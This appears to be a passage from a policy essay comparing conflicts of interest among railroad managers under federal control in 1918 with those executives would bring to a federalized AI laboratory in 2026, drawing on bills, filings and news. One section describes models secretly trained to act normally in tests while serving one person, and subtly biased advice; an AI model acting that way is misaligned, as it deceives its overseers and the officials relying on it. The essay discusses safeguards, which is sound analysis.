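At least three of the seven regional directors whom McAdoo listed in September 1918 later returned to the companies they had cut ties with that year. A. H. Smith became president of the New York Central again. *Hand-to-mouth buying*, from the later 1920s, lists C. H. Markham as chairman of the Illinois Central and Hale Holden as president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, which Holden had also headed before federal control. Time reported that Holden left in 1929 to chair the executive committee of the Southern Pacific.

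The same list shows Daniel Willard still heading the Baltimore & Ohio. McAdoo had removed him from operations in 1918, when Markham took over the region that included the railroad's eastern lines and began giving the orders there. Both men were now running separate private railroads again.

Frank Haigh Dixon made a broader claim about the people below them, writing in *Railroads and Government* that federal operation had been in the hands of "the same men who are again active in railroad affairs". He did not count them or report how many had rejoined their old companies. But most federal managers had come from the operating staffs of the railroads they managed, so those companies were the obvious places for them to go.

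A manager's return to his old company does not prove that he favored it while he worked for the government. Dixon thought the managers had served the public with "unwavering fidelity", and some of their actions support him. Robert Lovett, who had given up his railroad posts to take charge of spending on improvements, asked the companies what they needed and then "slashed ruthlessly" their requests. He allowed little except spending on safety or essential capacity. The Railroad Administration also opened the Pennsylvania's New York terminal to trains of the Baltimore & Ohio and the Lehigh Valley, a valuable privilege that the Pennsylvania would hardly have given its competitors in ordinary times.

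Dixon was well informed but not entirely detached. In his preface he thanked the director of the Bureau of Railway Economics, the railroads' own research organization, for advice and the use of its library. His example of Lovett is also ambiguous, because the companies would eventually have to pay for many of the improvements. Refusing an improvement could save them money even as it denied them a new freight yard.

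Most of the joint terminal operations ended when the owners got their railroads back from the government, and by the end of 1920 many companies were again competing to run the fastest passenger trains. Many of the same people managed the railroads before and after the change. They shared terminals while they worked for the government and competed when they worked for stockholders, which suggests that their employer influenced them more than old loyalties did. That would support McAdoo's rule. The managers' decision to let most of the arrangements end also suggests that they had not come to believe in unified railroads.

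Careful selection of managers was another safeguard, besides resignation. According to Dixon, the Railroad Administration made many railroad presidents federal managers, but sometimes chose a subordinate instead because it trusted the subordinate's loyalty more. These subordinates had usually been less involved in the company's wider corporate affairs. If federal managers behaved well, it may be because the government chose trustworthy people or because resignation changed their incentives. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how the rejected presidents would have behaved after resigning.

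### The charge that managers wanted federal control to fail

Railroad workers suspected that managers wanted federal control to fail so that Congress would not make it permanent. Organized labor wanted the government to buy the railroads. The Plumb Plan League's *Labor's Plan for Government Ownership and Democracy* (1919) proposed a board of fifteen directors. The President would choose five to represent the public, the operating officers would elect five, and the other employees would elect five.

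The plan's supporters claimed that two million railroad employees backed it. The plan gave managers a third of the seats, so its supporters were evidently willing to keep working with railroad officers as long as those officers did not have sole control. A Senate committee later recommended a similar mix for the railroads that the government seized in 1950.

Other supporters of public ownership took deliberate obstruction seriously. In *Public Ownership of Railroads*, Todd (1919) spoke for the Public Ownership League of America before a Senate committee and backed a bill that, in his summary, suggested punishing "those who wilfully obstruct the Government operation". The proposed penalty does not show that anyone had committed the offense. Todd also told the senators that the government had handled the railroads successfully despite extraordinary obstacles, so if he was right, any sabotage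 had little effect.

The wartime results support him on that point. The railroads were short of 148,000 freight cars in November 1917 but had a small surplus a year later, according to Financial History. They also carried more than 6.4 million soldiers with few delays. Managers trying to discredit the government would have had their best opportunity when traffic was heaviest, although obstructing the railroads during the war would also have harmed the Army and been much harder to excuse.

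The government still lost about $200 million in 1918, which Dixon attributed to the timing of wage and rate increases. Higher wages applied from January 1, but higher freight and passenger rates did not take effect until about July. McAdoo made both decisions, and even a federal manager completely loyal to the government could not have collected the missing six months of revenue. In 1919 the Railroad Administration faced coal and steel strikes, and it could not make long-term plans because Congress had not yet decided what would happen to the railroads.

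A comparison with private operation offers another test. If managers had been holding back, the railroads should have done better once the same people were working for the owners. They did much worse. The *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921) reports these results for the large railroads:

| | 1919 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Net earnings available for capital | $516.3 million | $62.3 million |
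| Operating expenses per $100 of revenue | $85.25 | $93.59 |

Net earnings fell by 88 percent. The first twelve months of private control, which ended in February 1921, were worse still.

The test has weaknesses. The railroads were still under federal control in January and February 1920, and their workers received a large raise later that year. For the first six months after it returned the railroads, the government also continued to guarantee the income of companies that accepted its offer, so their managers had little reason to economize. The figures cannot show that everyone worked hard for the government, but they make it difficult to argue that federal operation lost money mainly because private railroad men deliberately ran the railroads less well than they could have.

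Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo in January 1919, denied that federal operation had failed. In his final report, which Dixon quotes, he argued that it had provided a wartime service the country could not otherwise have obtained. He also thought it had cost the public considerably less, through rates and taxes together, than private control would have. Dixon agreed that federal control was necessary in wartime, but he called the comparison of costs "an idle question" because he thought private operation would have been impossible.

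Hines was not a committed supporter of government ownership. When he took office, he backed McAdoo's policy of either continuing federal control for five years or returning the railroads early, unless Congress quickly passed new laws, according to the newspaper report *Director Favors Federal Control*. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Ownership of Railroads Unwise* reported a later lecture in which he argued that railroads needed initiative and rivalry. With those opinions, he had little reason to exaggerate how well the government had run the railroads, except that he had been in charge of them and was defending his own record.

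Managers could also have resisted federal control while keeping traffic moving, by doing little to make shared terminals or common equipment permanent. This would have had almost no effect on the deficit. The quick return to separate terminals in 1920 is consistent with such resistance, but also with an honest belief that competition gave better service, which many people outside the industry shared.

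### Why the railroads could recruit on stricter terms

The Railroad Administration is the best evidence against Nelson's claim that the government could get experts only by leaving them on company pay. In 1918 it had 2,061 officers earning $5,000 or more, several times the number of executives serving in war production for a dollar a year or without compensation at the start of 1942. It made the most senior officers give up their company posts, and many of them took pay cuts. Dixon thought they had accepted "large financial sacrifice" for purely patriotic reasons.

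Patriotism alone can't explain the difference, because the United States was also at war in 1942. McAdoo's control of almost all the jobs was probably more important. A railroad officer who wanted to keep running trains on a major line in 1918 had to work for the government. If he stayed with his company, as many officers did, he would be looking after its stockholders, accounts and legal claims. A steel executive who turned Nelson down could return to his mill, keep his salary and authority, and reasonably tell himself that he was helping to win the war by making armor plate.

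Becoming a federal manager also required less of a change than joining Nelson's agency. A federal manager usually took charge of a railroad he already knew, often with the same colleagues. Executives who joined the agency had to leave their companies for an office in Washington, where they gave orders to an industry that included their competitors. Someone might refuse a pay cut to become a government official even if he would accept the same cut to keep doing his old job.

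The Railroad Administration still had to pay well. By January 1919, seventeen operating officials below the regional directors were earning $20,000 or more. Dixon wrote that the government had learned it could not keep efficient executives without salaries somewhat close to those in other fields. Nelson had no freight revenue to fund such salaries, and those he could normally offer were closer to $10,000.

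Such salaries cost little compared with the size of the business. Dixon calculated that McAdoo's saving of $4.6 million on senior officers came to no more than one-tenth of 1 percent of operating expenses. Their total pay was $16.7 million, so it would have been at most:

0.1% × ($16.7 million ÷ $4.6 million) = about 0.36% of operating expenses

Even the Railroad Administration could not get everyone full time. Henry Walters, who had been in charge of standardizing locomotives, asked McAdoo to release him from constant attendance in Washington. McAdoo regretted losing him but kept him as an adviser. An agency can use some experts only as advisers, provided it has enough full-time people to act on their advice.

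The comparison suggests that Nelson was right about the terms he could offer but had not shown that company pay was the only alternative. He might have kept many of the executives if Congress had let him match their pay on the condition that they resign from their companies. Nobody made that offer, so it is unknown how many would have accepted.

Another reason to be careful about applying the railroad example elsewhere is that McAdoo's recruits knew federal control was temporary and that his rule let them return to their companies afterwards. He might have found it much harder to recruit them otherwise.

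## Whether AI executives could run a federalized laboratory

A federalized laboratory would develop the most advanced AI models under federal ownership or control. The United States had no such laboratory in early December 2026. Several people who agree on little else had proposed similar arrangements that year, but they generally wrote more about who should own the laboratories than about who should run them.

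### Proposals for public control in 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised the possibility of nationalization himself in March, saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. Futurism reports that Altman added that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

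On June 5 President Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). His administration had already acquired stakes in more than 20 companies, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) objected that the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel had no legal basis. It also described a Republican bill that would write the practice of taking stakes into the Defense Production Act.

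By July, OpenAI was discussing a plan for the leading AI companies each to put 5 percent of their shares into a government fund, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, and the deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had already opposed federal stakes, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg thought Trump's plan would make George Orwell blush, according to Roytburg's *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* (2026).

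Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released a bill on June 18 that would take half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales through a one-time tax paid in the company's stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion in its announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but reported support for the general idea in both parties and within the industry.

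Others wanted full public ownership, at least in a crisis. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that if taxpayers had to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. In August, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed much the same if investors turned against OpenAI and Anthropic, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026).

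The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a crisis. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he was calling for a bailout, so he reposted the column three days later as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), with a preface explaining that the owners should get nothing. He wanted to use the Defense Production Act, which he had called "a messy law" in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*.

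Adam Thierer had rejected the whole range of proposals in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treated federal shareholdings as "soft" nationalization and outright ownership as "hard" nationalization. He thought either would require officials to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop, and he preferred broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is also relevant to conflicts of interest, because dollar-a-year men helped make such decisions in 1942.

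Trump was still considering stakes on November 1, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*.

### What the plans provide for managers

U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, has unusually detailed rules on company ties. It would create a seven-member commission to vote the government's shares. The President would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. One member would represent labor and another public safety or national security. Only one would need experience with AI systems, either in building them or in governing them.

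The commissioners could not own any interest in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not take a job with one for five years after leaving office. They would also have to stay out of decisions "uniquely affecting" certain former employers. The five-year ban is stricter than anything the Railroad Administration required, since William McAdoo's managers could rejoin their old companies as soon as federal control ended.

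But these rules apply to commissioners, who would not run the laboratories. The commission would choose as many of each company's directors as its votes allowed. The bill requires only that these directors be "qualified individuals" and sets no rules about their shares or former jobs. The draft is also slightly inconsistent about commissioners, since it bars anyone on an AI company's board from the commission but requires an annual report on what commissioners on such boards have done.

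The chief executives would probably keep their jobs. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. People with few company ties would therefore supervise managers who kept all their ties to the company.

A company director owes a duty to the company, a problem McAdoo had solved by removing people from their posts. The bill addresses it by letting the government's directors put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without being sued for it. The bill also requires AI companies to separate from other businesses within 90 days. An AI company could not share an officer or director with a company outside AI, or be partly owned by one.

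Other plans leave the choice of managers more open. *What AI nationalization could really look like* describes a "Humane AI Commission" that the AI strategist Charles Jennings proposed in 2023 as part of a plan to nationalize key parts of AI. The article also quotes an expert who expected Washington to prefer something easier and cheaper than taking control of a company. If so, the present executives would remain in charge, as they would if a fund held 5 percent of the shares, because a shareholder that small does not choose the management.

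### The ties an AI executive would bring

Shares are the largest tie between AI executives and their companies. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell stock to the public. Each of its seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, worth $14 billion, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). They have promised to give most of the money away, which is admirable but does not remove the conflict of interest. A founder who wants to spend the proceeds on malaria research has as much reason to want a high share price as one who wants to keep them, and may feel more justified in pursuing it.

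Anthropic's founders have voting power beyond their ordinary shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a special Class F share will let them largely run the company indefinitely. They and the employees can together also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. A founder could sell every ordinary share and still have a say in who ran the company after federal control ended.

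Promoting a deputy to replace the chief executive would not remove the conflict, because many employees below the founders also have large stakes. According to a projection in a Fortune headline that ran alongside Roytburg's article, the stock sale would make the average Anthropic employee worth over $40 million, and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more.

Suppliers and investors are harder to separate in AI than they were in steel, because the same company can be both. Amazon owns a share of Anthropic that analysts put in the middle or high teens, in percentage terms, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models. Suppose a federal manager of Anthropic persuaded Amazon to cut its prices by 5 percent, and Amazon owned 16 percent of the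 company:

Anthropic's saving: 5% × $100 billion = $5 billion

Amazon's share of that saving as an owner: 16% × $5 billion = $800 million

Amazon would still be $4.2 billion worse off, so it would resist. A manager who expected to need Amazon's money again after government control ended might not press Amazon very hard.

She would also have to deal with suppliers other than Amazon. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic also depends on a direct competitor, SpaceX's xAI division. PitchBook (2026) reports that either side can end their contract on 90 days' notice, and estimates that an emergency move elsewhere would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. An xAI executive on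 loan to the government would know that xAI could put Anthropic in serious difficulty by ending the contract.

Executives who expected to return to their companies would have much the same conflict of interest as the railroad men of 1918. Commitment to a mission is a less familiar source of conflict. OpenAI's founders, and then Anthropic's, started their companies because they feared what other developers would do with AI. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives have since co-opted both groups. Even if they are wrong, a founder who believes her laboratory is the safest one would still be loyal to it after selling her shares.

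Such a belief could conflict with government orders to slow down or to speed up. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A manager who thought this might resist an order to pause, while one who feared the result might quietly slow work that the government wanted done quickly. Ackerman quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to follow every instruction without regard to it.

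### What one percent of a laboratory is worth

Suppose the chief executive of a federalized laboratory earns a government salary of $250,000 and still owns 1 percent of the company, which is worth $900 billion:

Her stake: 1% × $900 billion = $9 billion

Her gain from a decision that raises the company's value by 1 percent: 1% × $9 billion = $90 million

In years of salary: $90 million ÷ $250,000 = 360 years

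She could easily face several decisions of that size in a year, such as when to release a model or whether to let a competitor use it. The Anthropic founders' actual stakes are more than 50% larger than hers. The White House could at least argue that the stakes Sacks kept were a small part of his wealth, but her shares might be nearly everything she owned.

Partial public ownership would reduce the conflict but not end it. Under Senator Sanders's bill, the company would issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to the government. If the company's total value did not change, the executive's 1 percent stake would become 0.5 percent, worth $4.5 billion. The same decision would then earn her $45 million, or 180 years of salary. If the government received only 5 percent in new shares, she would earn 342 years of salary.

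The government could instead buy all the shares at a fixed price, so that she would gain nothing from later increases in the company's value. She should not run the laboratory or supply the forecasts until the two sides had agreed on that price, because a 10 percent increase in the price would be worth $900 million to her. A guaranteed yearly payment based on past income, like the one the railroads received, would be a poor substitute, because investors value an AI company mainly for what they hope it will earn later.

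Confiscating Ackerman's shares would immediately remove her ordinary reason to favor the company. But the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so she would probably sue. If she had a 10 percent chance of recovering her $9 billion, the lawsuit would be worth about $900 million to her. The government would then rely on a manager with a very large claim against it and good reason to hope that federal control would be brief.

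She could also sell her shares on the market. As a full-time official, she could postpone the tax, which would be about $1.8 billion if the shares had cost her almost nothing. Finding buyers would be harder if several founders had to sell at once. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about $98 billion, and buyers who knew the founders had to sell could insist on a lower price.

### The four arrangements applied to the job

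Leaving the executives in place would be the quickest way to keep a laboratory running, but they would also keep all their existing ties. This arrangement worked tolerably well for steel because the government and the owners both wanted steel produced, but they might want different things from an AI model. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept its terms. Senators Warren and Kim condemned the threat.

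If Hegseth had taken control of Anthropic and left its management in place, he would have depended on Amodei to carry out the policy Amodei had just refused. If a new model had then turned out worse than Pentagon officials had hoped, they could not easily have told whether the researchers had held back.

Company pay would also preserve the executives' ties. Its original justification was that people could not live on government salaries, which hardly applies to a founder with $14 billion, who could work for a dollar a year without an employer's help. It applies better to a recently hired engineer with a mortgage and few shares, but under section 208, nobody the laboratory still paid could legally run it without a waiver. Company pay suits narrower jobs, such as that of a security specialist borrowed from a bank to help protect the laboratory's files.

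Disclosure, recusal and waivers are badly suited to someone who runs a whole company, and all three would leave the executive's ties in place. Few people would believe an official who certified that a $9 billion interest was unlikely to affect an executive's judgment.

Making executives resign from their companies and sell their shares would reduce conflicts of interest the most, though they would keep their opinions about AI and the hope of returning to those companies. They would also have to give up any special voting rights, which a rule about shares might not cover.

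A five-year ban on returning to the industry, like the one in Senator Sanders's bill, would address the conflict that arises when executives hope to go back. But it would mainly burden technical managers who still need to work, because AI changes so quickly that they might barely recognize the field after five years away. A billionaire founder could accept the ban much more easily, so the government might end up with the people who have the largest financial interests to sell.

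McAdoo could insist on strict terms because he controlled almost all the railroad jobs. A government that took over a single laboratory would lack that advantage, since the staff could leave for a competitor. Even if it took over all of them, an engineer with $40 million could retire. The government would have to persuade people to stay, and its best argument for many of them would be that the work matters and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It would therefore be recruiting people by appealing to their belief in the mission, which is the tie that remains after resignation.

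Severance could also change who runs Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the Long-Term Benefit Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If several founders resigned to become federal managers, the trust might represent the company in its dealings with them. This would resemble the separation McAdoo wanted between people who ran the railroads for the public and those who defended the stockholders.

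### Few experts and several rivals

McAdoo had more than 2,000 senior railroad officers and could choose among many companies' methods. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and most of the people who have managed that work own shares in one of them. A government could look for people who had already left, but someone who left a laboratory in late 2024, early enough to satisfy the two-year rule in Senator Sanders's bill, would have missed the development of every leading model in use in late 2026. She might still be a good commissioner but would need current staff to explain much of the work.

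The shortage matters most when the government needs someone to judge a competitor's model. By July 2026 the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT 5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs. Federal officials had also held up Anthropic's advanced Claude models until the government lifted certain export controls. Officials need technical advice to make such decisions, and the people who best understand a model's possible dangers often work for its maker's rivals.

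Suppose the head of a federalized OpenAI advises the government to delay an Anthropic model for three months. Anthropic loses $3 billion in sales, and a third of those customers come to OpenAI instead:

⅓ × $3 billion = $1 billion in extra sales for OpenAI

An executive who has sold her shares would get none of this money, but she may still want her laboratory to win, and her budget may depend on its success. Her advice could be correct and still look like an attack on a competitor. The Pennsylvania Railroad had a similar complaint in 1918, when the president of the rival New York Central was giving it orders.

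To judge whether the model was safe, she might also need to learn how Anthropic had trained it and which methods had failed. A rule could stop her from passing documents to her own researchers, but she would still know which experiments were not worth repeating. It would be better to let her give evidence and leave the decision to a panel that included people from several companies and some who worked for none.

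Senator Sanders's bill would forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing AI companies behave. This would help keep the government from running them as one business, as McAdoo ran the railroads. But it might also prevent the commission from getting all the laboratories to slow down together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and thinks the whole industry would have to slow down.

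### Managers who can shape the model

The managers of an AI laboratory decide which answers their researchers reward or discourage in training, so they can influence how a model responds to questions about the laboratory, its competitors and themselves. Railroad managers in 1918 could decide where trains went, but they could not use the trains to argue for their own interests.

Researchers who study how a small group could use AI to seize power take this possibility seriously. A leader who wants to break the law has normally needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. If AI systems did that work and their developers had trained them to obey one person, the leader would need far fewer willing people. The training might be open, such as making a model follow the head of an agency in all circumstances, or secret, so that the model behaved normally in tests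 and served that person only when the opportunity came. A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the strongest models for itself.

A less dramatic abuse would be harder to notice. Imagine that federal officials use the laboratory's model to compare bids, draft budgets and summarize complaints. They consult it on 10,000 decisions in a year, and its training tips 1 in 100 of them toward what the laboratory's manager would prefer:

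10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 decisions

A manager could bias a model toward her own laboratory without meaning to. If she sincerely thought that her laboratory was more careful than the others, she might approve training examples that reflected this view. Nobody looking at a single decision would notice the bias. The Truman Committee had much the same worry about the opinions of the dollar-a-year men, but those men could disagree with one another, whereas thousands of officials could be consulting copies of the same model, all with the same bias.

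Selling shares would not solve this problem, because a manager with no money at stake could still want power or admiration. If researchers use one model to help build the next, as Anthropic plans to do, a bias in the first could also carry over to its successors, even after she has left.

The government could require several people to approve any change in how a model treats officials or follows their orders, and keep a complete record of those changes. Outside testers could look for hidden loyalties without telling the managers when or how. The courts and Congress could have access to the same models as the executive branch. These safeguards would depend on reviewers who did not owe their jobs to the manager, but many of the people able to do the testing would come from the same few laboratories.

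### Officials without company ties

The government could avoid most of these company ties by choosing a general, a career official or a manager from another industry, but that person might not be competent to run the laboratory. An official who knew little about AI would probably depend on the laboratory's own staff, as Karl Bendetsen depended on railroad executives in 1950. The staff's interests would then affect her decisions through their advice, even if she had no conflicting interests of her own.

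Critics of public ownership expect poor results whoever is in charge. The American Action Forum argued that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicted that China would take the lead. Both are forecasts from groups that would oppose most government ownership. American railroads ran reasonably well under federal control in 1918, though their managers had spent their careers in the industry.

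More troubling, an official with no company ties might serve the President's private interests. Warren and Kim thought Trump and Hegseth were treating the Defense Production Act as a way to "extort American companies". A federal court in California later ruled, on August 27, 2026, that the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An official who wanted to punish a critic could do far more from inside a federalized laboratory, where he could dismiss researchers or change which tasks the model would refuse.

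A wealthy founder may find it easier to refuse such orders. Amodei could turn down the Pentagon's terms because he had a company behind him and did not need a government job. An appointee whose career depended on the President would have found it harder. So the ties that divide an executive's loyalty can also make her more independent, which is perhaps the strongest reason not to require her to cut them all. But that independence also lets her refuse lawful orders as well as illegal ones, and voters have no way to remove her.

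The government would have a conflict of interest as well if it owned shares in companies that it regulated. In an earlier essay, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspected that companies were willing to give up stock because they expected the government to protect its new investment with favorable policies. Suppose that the government held 5 percent of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, and was considering a safety rule that would lower the company's value by 10 percent:

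10% × $42.6 billion = $4.26 billion

An official who owned no shares could approve the rule without losing money herself, but the Treasury would lose billions and might ask her to reconsider. If the government held a 50 percent stake, its loss would be roughly ten times as large.

Senator Sanders's bill tries to protect its commissioners from political pressure. They would serve five-year terms, the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. But the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would supply all the lists of candidates, and both might belong to the President's party. The Supreme Court has also struck down similar limits on removing the heads of some agencies. And the bill does not extend these protections to the managers who would run the laboratories, so a President who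 could not dismiss the commissioners might pressure the managers instead.
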